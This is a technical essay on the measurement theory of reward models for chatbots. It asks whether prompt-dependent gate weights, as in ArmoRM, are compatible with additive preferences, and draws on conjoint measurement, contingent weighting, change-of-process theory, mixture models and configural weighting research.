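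The reversal refutes the assumption that attribute levels alone determine which response is better. The argument assumes that the value functions stay the same between prompts, that P and Q have the same levels in both, and that the two preferences are strict and opposite. It doesn't assume additivity. If we replace the sum with any other function $F$ of helpfulness and safety alone, the two prompts still require both $F(3,4) > F(5,2)$ and $F(3,4) < F(5,2)$, which is impossible. The ranking within each prompt remains additive.

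### How much has to change

Consider a response that is better than its rival by $g$ on helpfulness and worse by $l$ on safety. With gate weights $v_H$ and $v_S$, it wins when $v_H\,g > v_S\,l$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{v_S}{v_H} < \frac{g}{l}.$$

The winner therefore changes between two prompts whenever $g/l$ lies between their two weight ratios. If the scores can take any value, some pair of responses meets this condition however small the change in the ratio. For example, a gain of 1.02 in helpfulness outweighs a loss of 1 in safety when the weights are equal, but not when helpfulness has a weight of 0.49 and safety 0.51.

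With whole-number ratings, the weights can change somewhat without changing the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5, $g$ and $l$ can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so $g/l$ has just 11 possible values, and positive weights can produce only 12 different rankings without ties. For example, safety's weight can rise from 0.51 to 0.57 without changing the order of any two of the 25 combinations. The continuous scores that ArmoRM computes don't leave a range like this.

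If one response is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Decision theorists call this relation dominance. A pair that differs on only one attribute is a special case. The entire ranking also stays the same if all the weights change by the same positive factor, because their ratios don't change. In ArmoRM the weights sum to 1, so equal ratios mean identical weights.

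When there are only two attributes, these exceptions cover two thirds of the comparisons, so even a drastic change in weights leaves those unchanged. The 25 combinations form 300 pairs. In 100 of them the two responses share a level, and in another 100 one response is better on both attributes. Changing the weights from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2 reverses the order in 92 of the remaining 100 pairs, and the other 8 are tied in one of the two prompts.

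Dominance could become very rare as attributes are added. With 19 unrelated scores, one response would dominate the other in only about one pair in 262,000. ArmoRM's 19 scores are heavily correlated, so dominance is probably much more common than that, and the gate can change fewer rankings than one would expect from the number of weights.

All of this requires weights above zero. According to Uğur and colleagues, Muhakim, the Turkish legal reward model, uses top-k selection, in which only the attributes most relevant to a prompt contribute to the final weights. Two answers that differ only in their case-law references could then tie on one question but not on another. Dominance also fails if a coefficient changes sign, as the one for verbosity might in ArmoRM.

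### Why checking one attribute at a time misses the problem

In the example, increasing either helpfulness or safety makes a response better on both prompts, so a developer who varied one attribute at a time would find nothing wrong.

We can treat the prompt as another attribute, alongside helpfulness and safety. Bouyssou and Pirlot call preferences weakly independent if the order of the levels on each attribute doesn't depend on the other attributes. Full independence requires the same of every group of attributes. Helpfulness and safety each meet this condition individually, but as a group they don't, because the order of (5, 2) and (3, 4) depends on the prompt.

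Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give an example with school marks out of 100 in mathematics, physics and languages. An examiner who cares about science compares two students who both have 40 in mathematics. One has 90 in physics and 60 in languages, and the other has 60 in physics and 90 in languages. The examiner prefers the student who is better at physics, because a student who is weak in one science should at least be good at the other. If both students have 80 in mathematics, the examiner prefers the one who is better at languages.

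A higher mark in any subject still helps every student. But the trade-off between physics and languages depends on the mathematics mark, just as the trade-off between helpfulness and safety depends on the prompt. Grabisch and Labreuche think weak independence holds in most decision problems, while full independence is quite a strong condition that often fails.

Sometimes even weak independence fails. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. The length of a chatbot's response may work the same way, since some requests call for more text and others for less.

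### Moving the weight into the attribute

Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures of independence on badly chosen attributes. On this view, a diner whose taste in wine seems inconsistent actually cares about how well the wine suits the food. If we score that suitability directly, independence holds again.

The same repair seems to work for a gate. If adjusted safety is the safety score multiplied by its weight for the prompt, and adjusted helpfulness is defined the same way, the total is the sum of the two, with no weights left to change. One pair of value functions, each returning its input, then reproduces every ranking for every prompt.

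The adjusted levels, however, mean different things in different prompts. An adjusted safety of 0.8 corresponds to a safety score of 1, the worst possible, on the chemicals question and to a score of 4 on the short story. A developer who wants to block every response with a safety score below 3 would have to set the limit at 2.4 for the chemicals question and 0.6 for the short story. P and Q no longer produce a contradiction, but only because P no longer has the same levels in both prompts.

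This repair is also too easy to achieve. Suppose each prompt $x$ has its own value functions $u_i^x$, possibly unrelated to those of any other prompt. If we define the adjusted level of attribute $i$ as $u_i^x(a_i)$, the sum of adjusted levels reproduces the preferences in every prompt. This works whenever preferences are additive within each prompt, so its success is no evidence of a connection between prompts. Fixed additivity is interesting because it would let us use trade-offs from one prompt to predict choices on another, and the adjusted levels don't allow that.

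A more transparent version keeps the prompt in the formula. Grabisch and Labreuche study a model that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed in 1967, in which each term of a sum may depend on several attributes at once. If the prompt counts as an attribute, a gated total has this form:

$$R = t_H(x, h) + t_S(x, s), \qquad t_H(x,h) = v_H(x)\,h, \quad t_S(x,s) = v_S(x)\,s.$$

In return, the terms in Fishburn's model are less uniquely determined. If two terms share an attribute, we can add any function of that attribute to one and subtract it from the other without changing the total. Here both terms contain the prompt, so we could add 10 to the helpfulness term on every chemicals question and subtract 10 from the safety term. This would change no totals or preferences, so we can't tell from preferences whether helpfulness contributes more to the total on one prompt than on another.

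Adjusting the levels is easier to justify if the original scores were misleading. ArmoRM's heads also take the prompt as input, so a safety score of 0.8 may not represent the same degree of safety after a question about chemicals as after a request for a story. Raters may also apply stricter standards to some topics. The proof still holds for the model's scores, but we can extend its conclusion to people's preferences only if we have reason to believe that equal scores represent equally safe responses.

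### A fixed scale with a curve

Trade-offs can also seem to change when people's preferences are fixed but the value of an attribute rises unevenly. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example in which a consultant chooses an office. Starting from an office close to 70% of clients, the consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting if that share rose to 78%. Starting from 78%, the share would have to rise to 88%. The consultant's preferences are the same throughout, but the gain needed to make up for five minutes grows from 8 percentage points to 10 because each extra point of client access is worth a little less than the one before.

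Safety may well behave like this. Suppose each level of helpfulness adds 1 to the value of a response in every prompt, and safety has these values:

| Safety level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

Raising safety from level 1 to level 2 is worth four levels of helpfulness, but raising it from 4 to 5 is worth only half a level. If a prompt about chemicals mostly produces responses at safety levels 1 and 2, and a maths problem mostly produces responses at levels 4 and 5, safety will seem to matter far more on the first prompt, although both prompts share the same scale.

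A gate trained on such choices would probably output changing weights, because it can't apply a curve to the scale. The weights must be 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety to match the steps at the bottom of the safety scale, and about 0.67 and 0.33 to match the step at the top. The table compares the totals from the fixed curve with those from this gate.

| Prompt | Responses (helpfulness, safety) | Fixed curve | Gate |
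|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | (5, 1) and (3, 2) | 5 and **7** | 1.8 and **2.2** |
| Maths | (5, 4) and (3, 5) | **12** and 10.5 | **4.7** and 3.7 |
| Chemicals | P (5, 2) and Q (3, 4) | 9 and **10** | 2.6 and **3.8** |
| Maths | P (5, 2) and Q (3, 4) | 9 and **10** | **4.0** and 3.3 |

Both models predict the same winners in the first two rows, which show the kinds of responses each prompt usually gets. Their predictions differ only in the last row, which involves a maths answer with a safety level of 2.

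Wang and colleagues use almost exactly this contrast between risky prompts and maths problems to motivate ArmoRM's gate. The contrast is compatible with changing weights, but fixed weights could also produce it, because nearly all answers to a maths problem are safe. On a curved scale, the remaining differences in safety add little to the score. Even on a straight scale, safety would hardly affect the ranking, because equally safe answers get the same contribution from it.

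A gate may still be useful on maths problems because it can limit noise from the safety head. The safety head will give slightly different scores to two harmless solutions, and a large fixed weight would turn that noise into a difference in reward. Lowering the weight reduces this effect, but the benefit comes from limiting the reward model's errors, not from a difference in what people value.

More data of the usual kind can't settle the matter. Suppose safety never exceeds 3 on chemicals questions and never falls below 4 on maths problems, and the weights really do change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing each total by its helpfulness weight doesn't affect the rankings and gives

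$$h + 4s \;\text{ (chemicals)}, \qquad h + 0.25\,s \;\text{ (maths)}.$$

One fixed value function now fits both prompts. It rises by 4 per level from level 1 to level 3 and by 0.25 from level 4 to level 5. The step from level 3 to level 4 can have any positive size because no comparison under either prompt depends on it. The same function would still predict every choice in a million such comparisons.

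The two explanations can be separated only if the same attribute levels appear in both contexts. An experimenter could write a maths solution that also includes dangerous advice, or answers about chemicals that are all safe but differ in how careful they are. If people prefer Q to P on the chemicals question and P to Q on the maths problem, no curve can explain the reversal. If they prefer Q on both, the gate's changing weights were a substitute for a curve. The experimenter would also have to check that raters see the two safety levels as equal, for the reasons given above.

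Some methods produce prompt-dependent weights that don't measure trade-offs. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) trains a small model to predict weights from the prompt. Its training targets are the normalized scores that several reward models give each preferred response, so an attribute gets a high weight when the preferred response scores high on it. If a harmless solution to a maths problem scores 0.9 on both safety and helpfulness, the two attributes get equal weights, even if every rejected solution was equally harmless and safety had no influence on the choice. A curved scale implies nearly the opposite, since safety matters most where its level is low. Differences in these weights between prompts therefore reflect the levels that good responses tend to reach, not how much of one attribute people would give up for another.

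### Reversals between choosing and matching

Psychologists have long run experiments that keep the options the same and change the context. The context is usually the way people have to respond, but the same logic applies to prompts. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published in 1988) compared choosing with matching in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. In matching, a person sees two options with one value missing and fills in the value that would make them equally attractive. The standard theory assumes procedure invariance, so both methods should give the same order of preference.

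One of their problems concerned two road-safety programmes for Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. Programme X would reduce the deaths to 500 and cost $55 million a year. Programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them picked X, which would save more lives.

Others saw the same figures with one number missing and filled it in. Someone who wrote $40 million for the missing cost of X, for example, would consider X too expensive at $55 million and so would prefer Y. Only about 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

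No fixed curve can explain this result, because the deaths and costs were the same in both tasks. Tversky and his co-authors concluded that the weights depend on the task, an account they call contingent weighting. The more important attribute, here the number of deaths, counts for more when people choose than when they match.

Later experiments extended the pattern. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave monetary equivalents. When they rated options, the frequency was in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the most important attribute gets more weight when the goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them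 equal.

This matters because conjoint measurement uses ties to establish equal steps, and finding those ties is a matching task, while reward models usually learn from choices. If the road-safety result carries over, whichever attribute raters consider more important, helpfulness or safety, would probably get a lower weight from matching than from choices, even with the same raters and prompt.

### Whether the weights or the rule changed

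People can order the same options differently in different contexts, but not necessarily because their weights change. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, tested contingent weighting on a different pair of tasks and found that it didn't fit.

The experiment used 36 gambles, one for each combination of six probabilities of winning, from 5% to 94%, and six prizes, from $3 to $56.70. Students at Berkeley either rated how attractive each gamble was, from 0 to 80, or stated the most they would pay to play it. About 40 students were in each condition.

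Rating and pricing put the gambles in different orders. Raters gave a 94% chance of $3 a mean rating of 55 and a 5% chance of $56.70 a mean rating of 42, but the students who stated prices offered an average of $2.03 for the first gamble and $3.12 for the second. In another comparison, 54% of raters put the 94% chance of $3 above a 17% chance of $56.70, while 89% of those stating prices put it below.

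Contingent weighting explains this by giving the prize more weight in the pricing task, since prizes and prices are both in dollars. In this account, the value of a gamble with probability $p$ and prize $A$ is $p^a A^b$, and the exponents are the weights. The logarithm turns the product into a weighted sum:

$$\log\left(p^a A^b\right) = a \log p + b \log A.$$

If only $a$ and $b$ differ between the tasks, each attribute's contribution in one task must be a constant multiple of its contribution in the other. Changing the weight on prizes multiplies every step on the prize scale by the same factor, so the ratio between any two steps stays the same.

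Mellers and her co-authors checked this by transforming the ratings and prices, without changing their order, until each set was as close to additive as possible. They then plotted the contributions from the two tasks against each other. Contingent weighting predicts straight lines, but the plots were curved. Going from $3 to $9.70 added more than going from $17.50 to $56.70 in the prices, but less in the ratings. No pair of positive weights can produce that switch. The switch would be weak evidence alone, because it depends partly on average prices that differ by only 3 and 8 cents, but the same curvature appears across the whole range of both attributes.

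Their alternative, change-of-process theory, keeps people's scales for probability and money fixed and changes the rule for combining them. In this theory, raters add the subjective probability $s$ and the utility $u$ of the prize, as $c\,s + u$ with a constant $c$, while people who state prices multiply them, as $s\,u$. The logarithm of the product is $\log s + \log u$, so the contributions in the pricing task should be logarithms of those in the rating task, and they found that kind of curve. With one set of scales for both tasks, the theory left at most 1.4% of the variation in the average responses unexplained.

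The rule could instead stay additive while the scales change shape between tasks. The orderings alone can't exclude this, because the logarithm of a product of positive numbers is a sum. Mellers and colleagues object that a change of scale could have produced any curve, so it would be a coincidence that the curve was logarithmic. They also point out that their theory, again with the same scales for both tasks, fitted a second experiment in which every gamble had both a possible gain and a possible loss.

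A third experiment changed the set of gambles but kept the rating task. Adding makes little sense when the prize is zero, because it would make a gamble more attractive as the probability of winning nothing rose. When the set included gains and losses but no prizes at or near zero, 67% of participants gave ratings that looked additive. When it also included such prizes and a very low probability, only 37% did, and the share whose ratings looked multiplicative rose from 21% to 63%. Participants seem to have switched rules when the other gambles exposed the flaw in adding.

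A change of context doesn't always change preferences, though. In the first experiment, some students saw the 36 gambles among many poor ones and others saw them among many good ones. The first group rated the 36 gambles about 10 points higher, but the order of the ratings was nearly the same in both groups. A shift in ratings alone therefore doesn't show that people trade off attributes differently.

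Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, had each student do all the tasks, so differences between groups can't explain the reversals. The reversals persisted in a version where students played some of their higher-ranked gambles for real money, so that inconsistent rankings could cost them something. Students also compared gambles in pairs and said how strongly they preferred one. Fitting those judgments required weights that depended on the pair, and an attribute got more weight when the two gambles differed more on it.

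*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* similarly assumes that the ideal weights for judging chatbot responses can depend on the prompt and on both responses being compared. A gate that takes only the prompt as input can't represent the dependence on the responses.

The objection to contingent weighting covers prices and ratings. Mellers and her co-authors did not compare choosing with matching, so the road-safety result stands, and a change of weights remains a reasonable explanation for it. Neither group studied how people judge answers to different prompts, but the dispute still matters for reward model design because a gate can change the weights on attributes but not the rule that combines them.

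Suppose that, on chemicals questions, people multiply helpfulness by safety, so that a completely unsafe answer is worthless however helpful it is. With both attributes on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0 is worth 0, and an answer with helpfulness 0.1 and safety 0.2 is worth 0.02. A gate with weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety gives them 0.20 and 0.18, so the unsafe answer scores higher. Raising the weight on safety to 0.9 puts this pair in the right order. But as long as helpfulness has any weight, some answer with slightly positive scores on both attributes will score below the unsafe one.

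## Additivity within a single prompt

Prompt-dependent weights rule out a single additive scale for all prompts, but the reward can still be additive within each prompt. If the gate depends only on the prompt, the weights are the same for every response to that prompt, and the reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores. The model's rankings of those responses therefore satisfy all the cancellation conditions by construction. This does not show that people's preferences satisfy them.

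One benefit is that the gap between two responses splits exactly into one term per attribute, the weight times the difference in scores.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, use these terms to work out what the parts of a reward model do. Their model has a prompt-only gate and 20 linear heads, all trained on choices alone, so the heads have no names. For each head, they collect the response pairs with the largest terms and have a language model describe what the pairs have in common. On a Reddit dataset, the head and the whole model scored the same response higher in about 93% of these pairs, compared with 78% of pairs selected by gate weight alone. Part of this gap is expected, because a large term moves the total in the head's direction. Removing the head changed the winner in only about 8% of the pairs under either method, so the remaining heads usually gave the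 same winner.

### Conditional additive independence

Decision theorists have a name for this structure. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, first published in 1995, call two groups of attributes $X$ and $Y$ conditionally additively independent given $Z$ if they are additively independent whenever $Z$ is held at a fixed value. They show that this is the case exactly when utility can be written as

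$$u = f(X,Z) + g(Z,Y).$$

A gated total takes this form in Fishburn's model, with helpfulness as $X$, safety as $Y$ and the prompt as $Z$. Bacchus and Grove draw such structures as graphs. The graph of a gated model has a line from the prompt to each attribute and no lines between attributes.

Bacchus and Grove's definition of additive independence is stricter than the one in conjoint measurement because it uses lotteries. Two attributes are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that offer the same chances on each attribute separately, however the levels are combined. In their example, having both health and wealth is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. A lottery that gives each of the four outcomes a 25% chance has an expected utility of 2, while one with a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither has an expected utility of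 2.5. Each lottery offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but the person prefers the second, so the attributes are not additively independent.

Conjoint measurement uses only the order of the four outcomes, and that order is additive. Scoring health as 2 and wealth as 1 gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which rank the outcomes in the same order. Rankings of guaranteed outcomes can therefore be additive even when preferences between lotteries are not.

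The difference matters when developers train a chatbot with a reward model. Training raises the average reward of the chatbot's sampled responses, so the reward works as a utility for lotteries. Suppose that, on one prompt, half of a chatbot's answers are both helpful and safe and the other half are neither. Half of another chatbot's answers are helpful but unsafe, and the rest are safe but unhelpful. If each attribute is scored 0 or 1, any gated sum gives the two chatbots the same average reward. People might strongly prefer one of them, but comparisons between single responses wouldn't reveal that preference.

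### One unit and separate zeros for each prompt

If preferences on a prompt satisfy the conditions of additive conjoint measurement, the usual uniqueness result applies to that prompt alone. We can then replace its value functions $u_i^x$ only with

$$\tilde u_i^x = \alpha_x\, u_i^x + \beta_i^x, \qquad \alpha_x > 0.$$

The zeros and the shared unit are therefore arbitrary on each prompt separately. For example, with weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, we can replace $0.2h$ and $0.8s$ with $h$ and $4s$, or with $h + 7$ and $4s - 3$, without changing any ranking.

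The preferences thus establish that one point of safety is worth four points of helpfulness on this prompt, but not that the weight is 0.8. Birnbaum's *Multiattribute judgment* (2021) points out that weights and scale values can't be separated in an additive model, because multiplying a weight by a constant and dividing the scale by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. A gate weight has a definite size only because the developers chose the range of the attribute score.

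### When attribute scores move together

The uniqueness result requires many combinations of attribute levels, and real responses may not supply them. Theory that holds for the full set of combinations doesn't automatically hold for a subset. Wakker (1991) notes in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach* that researchers had often assumed that it does.

Suppose raters judge responses by the sum of helpfulness and correctness, both on a scale from 0 to 4, but the two ratings of a response never differ by more than one point. Only 13 of the 25 combinations occur. The raters are indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), between (2, 1) and (1, 2), and so on up the scale. Each tie equates a step in helpfulness with the same step in correctness, so none compares a lower step with a higher one.

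As a result, any increasing function $U$ fits all the preferences if we use it for both attributes. The values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 work, but so do 0, 1, 10, 11 and 100. To rule out the second set, we need a combination such as (2, 0). The raters would find it exactly as good as (1, 1), so

$$U(2) + U(0) = 2\,U(1),$$

and the first two steps must be equal. The missing responses are the ones that are much more helpful than correct, or the reverse.

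HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, and presumably few of its responses are unnatural. One comparison can show that a rater preferred $A$ to $B$, but not the size of any step. An interval scale for a single prompt would require a set of responses written for that purpose, including some unnatural ones.

### Gates that take the response as input

All of this depends on the weights staying the same from one response to the next, which they don't in *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026). AdaJudge computes three scores from the response, using its last token, the average over its tokens and an attention-weighted average. A gate then combines the scores with weights that sum to 1. The paper describes the gate as conditioned on the prompt, but the gate also takes as input the three summaries used to compute the scores, so two answers to the same prompt can get different weights.

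AdaJudge's scores reflect where in a text the evidence lies, and they don't stand for qualities such as safety. But the same kind of gate could also weight named attributes, and it would be much more flexible than ArmoRM's. It could reproduce any rule whose result lies between the lowest and the highest attribute score. With two attributes, a total of $F$ requires a safety weight of

$$v_S = \frac{h - F}{h - s}.$$

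A gate that sees the response as well as the prompt could represent raters who multiply helpfulness by safety, which a prompt-only gate can't do in general. On scales from 0 to 1, the square root of the product ranks responses exactly as the product does, and it lies between the two scores, so it can be written as a weighted average of them. An answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0 gets a safety weight of 1 and a total of 0. An answer with helpfulness 0.1 and safety 0.2 gets a safety weight of about 0.41 and a total of about 0.14, so it ranks higher, as it does under the product.

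This flexibility can mean that the scales are no longer interval scales. Suppose helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 10, and a gate gives a weight of 0.8 to the lower score and 0.2 to the higher. The table lists how far helpfulness must fall to exactly offset each of two gains in safety.

| Gain in safety | Offsetting fall from high helpfulness | Offsetting fall from low helpfulness |
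|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 9 to 5 | 0.25 to 0 |
| 9 to 10 | 9 to 8.75 | 0.25 to 0 |

If the ranking were additive, the first row would mean that the step from 5 to 9 is as large as the step from 0 to 0.25, and the second row would mean that the step from 8.75 to 9 is too. The step from 5 to 9 would then be no larger than its last quarter point, which is impossible if more helpfulness is always better.

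If the gate's weights depend on the response as well as the prompt, a response that is better on every attribute can still get a lower total. Suppose one response scores 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, and the gate gives these attributes weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Its total is 0.77. A second response scores 0.6 and 0.9, but if the gate gives it weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its total is only 0.63. If the weights are positive and depend only on the prompt, the response that is better on both attributes always gets the higher total.

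### Mixing probabilities instead of scores

A model can also lose additivity when its weights depend only on the prompt, if it applies them to choice probabilities instead of scores. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that each recorded choice comes from one of $K$ hidden groups of raters. Each group has its own reward function $r_k$, and the prompt determines the probability $w_k(x)$ that the rater belongs to group $k$:

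$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big).$$

ArmoRM adds the scores and then applies the logistic function once, whereas MiCRo applies it to each group's difference in scores and averages the results. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses the same kind of mixture to train language models directly on preferences.

The order of these operations can decide whether a ranking exists at all. Consider three responses with these scores from three heads:

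| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With equal weights, the summed scores tie, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance for either response in every pair. If the three heads' probabilities are averaged instead, A has about a 53% chance of beating B, because the score differences of 1, −2 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 73%, 12% and 73%. The comparisons of B with C and of C with A have the same differences in another order, so B has the same chance of beating C, and C of beating A.

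Multiplying all score differences by 3 raises each majority to about 64%, and with larger multipliers it approaches two thirds. No scores for A, B and C can reproduce this cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they are transitive, meaning that whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

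The cycle is a version of Condorcet's voting paradox. With a large multiplier, each head acts almost like a voter who always picks its higher-scoring response. The first head ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings to illustrate how majority preferences can be cyclic when every rater is consistent. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that voting among three such models can produce cycles of any length and strength. It also proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce a cycle. Models that allow cycles are therefore harder to fit, because without concavity a fitting procedure can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best fit.

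The right rule depends on what the heads represent. Adding the scores makes sense if they are qualities that one person weighs, while mixing the probabilities is the natural choice if they are groups of people who disagree. In the second case, every group could have additive preferences on a prompt while their pooled choices form a cycle, so a cycle in pooled data doesn't show that any individual's judgments are non-additive.

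MiCRo's heads resembled groups of attributes. When Shen and colleagues trained five heads on choices derived from HelpSteer2's ratings, three were best at predicting helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the other two were best at predicting complexity and verbosity. This fits the strong correlations among HelpSteer2's attributes.

Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error it can't eliminate when groups of raters differ. But the proof applies to any prediction made without knowing the rater's group, including the mixture's own. If half of the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the best prediction for a rater whose group is unknown is 50%, and a single model can make that prediction by giving A and B equal scores. The cycle is a clearer example of something only the mixture can represent.

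### Weights that depend on both responses

The pair-dependent weights in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* are more flexible still. Ideally, they are near 1 for the qualities that matter in a comparison and near 0 for the rest. This ideal is theoretical, and no one has built a gate that achieves it, but *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents a working system with a similar dependence on the responses. Its reward model writes principles for judging based on the question and the responses, then writes critiques that apply them, so even the list of attributes can change with the responses.

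When weights depend on the pair, a response need not have one score that is valid in every comparison, so cycles can occur again. Take the same three responses and give half the weight to the attribute on which two responses differ most and a quarter to each of the others. A's advantage over B is then

$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 = -0.5,$$

so B beats A. By the same calculation, C beats B and A beats C. The cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one from the mixture. The weights in this example are invented, but the students who compared gambles for Mellers and colleagues also gave an attribute more weight when two gambles differed more on it.

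### Whether people's judgments are additive

A prompt-only gate imposes additivity within each prompt, whether or not people judge that way. Psychologists have tested additivity in other kinds of judgments, and much of the evidence is against it.

In late 2020, before the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorized in the United States, Birnbaum asked 104 students how likely they would be to accept hypothetical vaccines. The vaccines varied in price ($20, $400 or $10,000), risk (from sore arms to heart attacks) and effectiveness (between 10% and 50% of vaccinated people got sick). Some of the 119 descriptions mentioned only one or two of the three attributes.

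Raising a vaccine's effectiveness added less to its rating when its price or risk was high, whereas additive ratings would rise by the same amount at every price and risk. In the model that Birnbaum fitted to the average ratings, going from the lowest effectiveness to the highest adds about 4.4 points to the rating of a cheap, low-risk vaccine but only about 1.5 points to that of an expensive, high-risk one.

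The model uses configural weighting, in which an attribute's weight depends on how its value ranks among the others:

$$J = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i} + \omega\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min}).$$

Here $s_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ and $s_0$ is a starting impression. The fitted $\omega$ was −0.21, and a negative $\omega$ moves weight from the best attribute to the worst. Effectiveness has a weight of 0.38 when its value is the middle of the three, 0.59 when it is the worst and 0.17 when it is the best. When Birnbaum fitted the model to each student separately, $\omega$ was negative for 83 of the 104.

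### Averaging and adding

The first part of the formula is a weighted average, and the students' ratings supported averaging over adding. In an additive model, price has the same effect whether or not the description mentions risk and effectiveness, but in an averaging model it has less effect when they are mentioned, because each extra attribute adds its weight to the denominator. For each of the three attributes, the effect was larger when it appeared alone than with the other two for at least 86 of the 104 students.

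This finding is consistent with a weighted sum within a prompt. If every description mentions all three attributes, an average with constant weights is a weighted sum divided by a constant, so the two rules give the same rankings and their ratings differ only in scale. Birnbaum could tell them apart only because some descriptions left attributes out. For example, adding an attribute with a value of 6 to one with a value of 9 raises the sum from 9 to 15 but lowers an equally weighted average from 9 to 7.5.

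ArmoRM computes all 19 attribute scores for every response, and its weights always sum to 1. Its total is therefore both a weighted sum and a weighted average, and choices between responses to one prompt could not be used to tell which description is better. The distinction would matter if raters ignored attributes that don't apply to a response, such as code readability for an answer without code.

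Configural weighting is a more serious problem because it remains even when every attribute is present. An average with constant weights can't explain why effectiveness mattered less for vaccines that were bad in other ways.

### Ratings, rankings and reversals

An interaction in ratings doesn't prove that the ranking is non-additive. If people's impressions were additive but their ratings rose exponentially with the impression, good attributes would appear to reinforce each other, but taking the logarithm of the ratings would make them additive again. Conjoint measurement uses only the order of the ratings, so it would detect no violation of additivity.

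Birnbaum tested this explanation in 1974 with descriptions of people. The interaction persisted when participants rated disliking instead of liking and when they drew lines instead of giving numbers. They also judged the difference between a "loyal and understanding" person and a "loyal and obnoxious" one to be about twice that between a "malicious and understanding" person and a "malicious and obnoxious" one. If liking were a sum, the two differences would be equal. This is good evidence that liking isn't a sum, but an additive model could still reproduce the ranking, as it would if people multiplied positive values.

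Reversals of preference provide stronger evidence. Consider two gambles, each with three equally likely prizes. One offers $2, $40 or $44, and the other offers $2, $10 or $98. Birnbaum's configural model predicts that people will prefer the first. If we replace the $2 prize in both with $108, it predicts that they will prefer the second. Weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from the worst prize to the best, reproduce the switch:

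| Shared prize | With $40 and $44 | With $10 and $98 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | **21.7** | 20.7 |
| $108 | 52.7 | **55.7** |

This switch violates single cancellation, so no curved scale for the prizes or the ratings can explain it. Birnbaum counts more than 40 studies that found similar violations. People also violated the condition when they used several advisers' predictions to value investments.

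The prizes of a gamble are not qualities of a text, so this doesn't settle how people judge chatbot responses, but Birnbaum lists eight kinds of evaluation in which low values reduced the influence of the other information, including judgments of used cars, employees and moral character. The direction of the interaction also depends on the judge's point of view. It reversed in all 11 tests when people named the lowest price a seller should accept for a used car instead of the highest price a buyer should pay. A rater deciding whether an answer is acceptable seems closer to a buyer, and so would give extra weight to the answer's worst quality.

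Some developers want their reward models to be non-additive. *FACES* (2026), a paper on chatbots that provide emotional support, presents a reward that averages three scores for understanding the user but gives a zero for strategy or response quality a veto over the total. The paper argues that, in a sum, strong understanding could hide a poor strategy. If a veto sets the total to zero, two responses with a zero for strategy tie even when one shows much better understanding. The same difference in understanding matters once both have a better strategy, which violates single cancellation on one prompt.

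### How configural weights can look like a gate

Configural weighting could also produce the data that seem to require a gate. Suppose that raters always give a weight of 0.7 to whichever of helpfulness and safety is worse and 0.3 to the other, and that safety is usually the worse one on questions about chemicals and the better one on maths problems. A gate trained on their choices would learn a safety weight of about 0.7 for chemicals and 0.3 for maths, even though the raters use the same rule for both.

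If safety is the lower score in every response to a prompt, this rule is a weighted sum, so it passes every test of additivity. Mathematicians use this property to study the Choquet integral, a family of rules whose weights depend on the order of the scores. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) builds additive representations on separate regions, then matches their zeros and units where the regions overlap.

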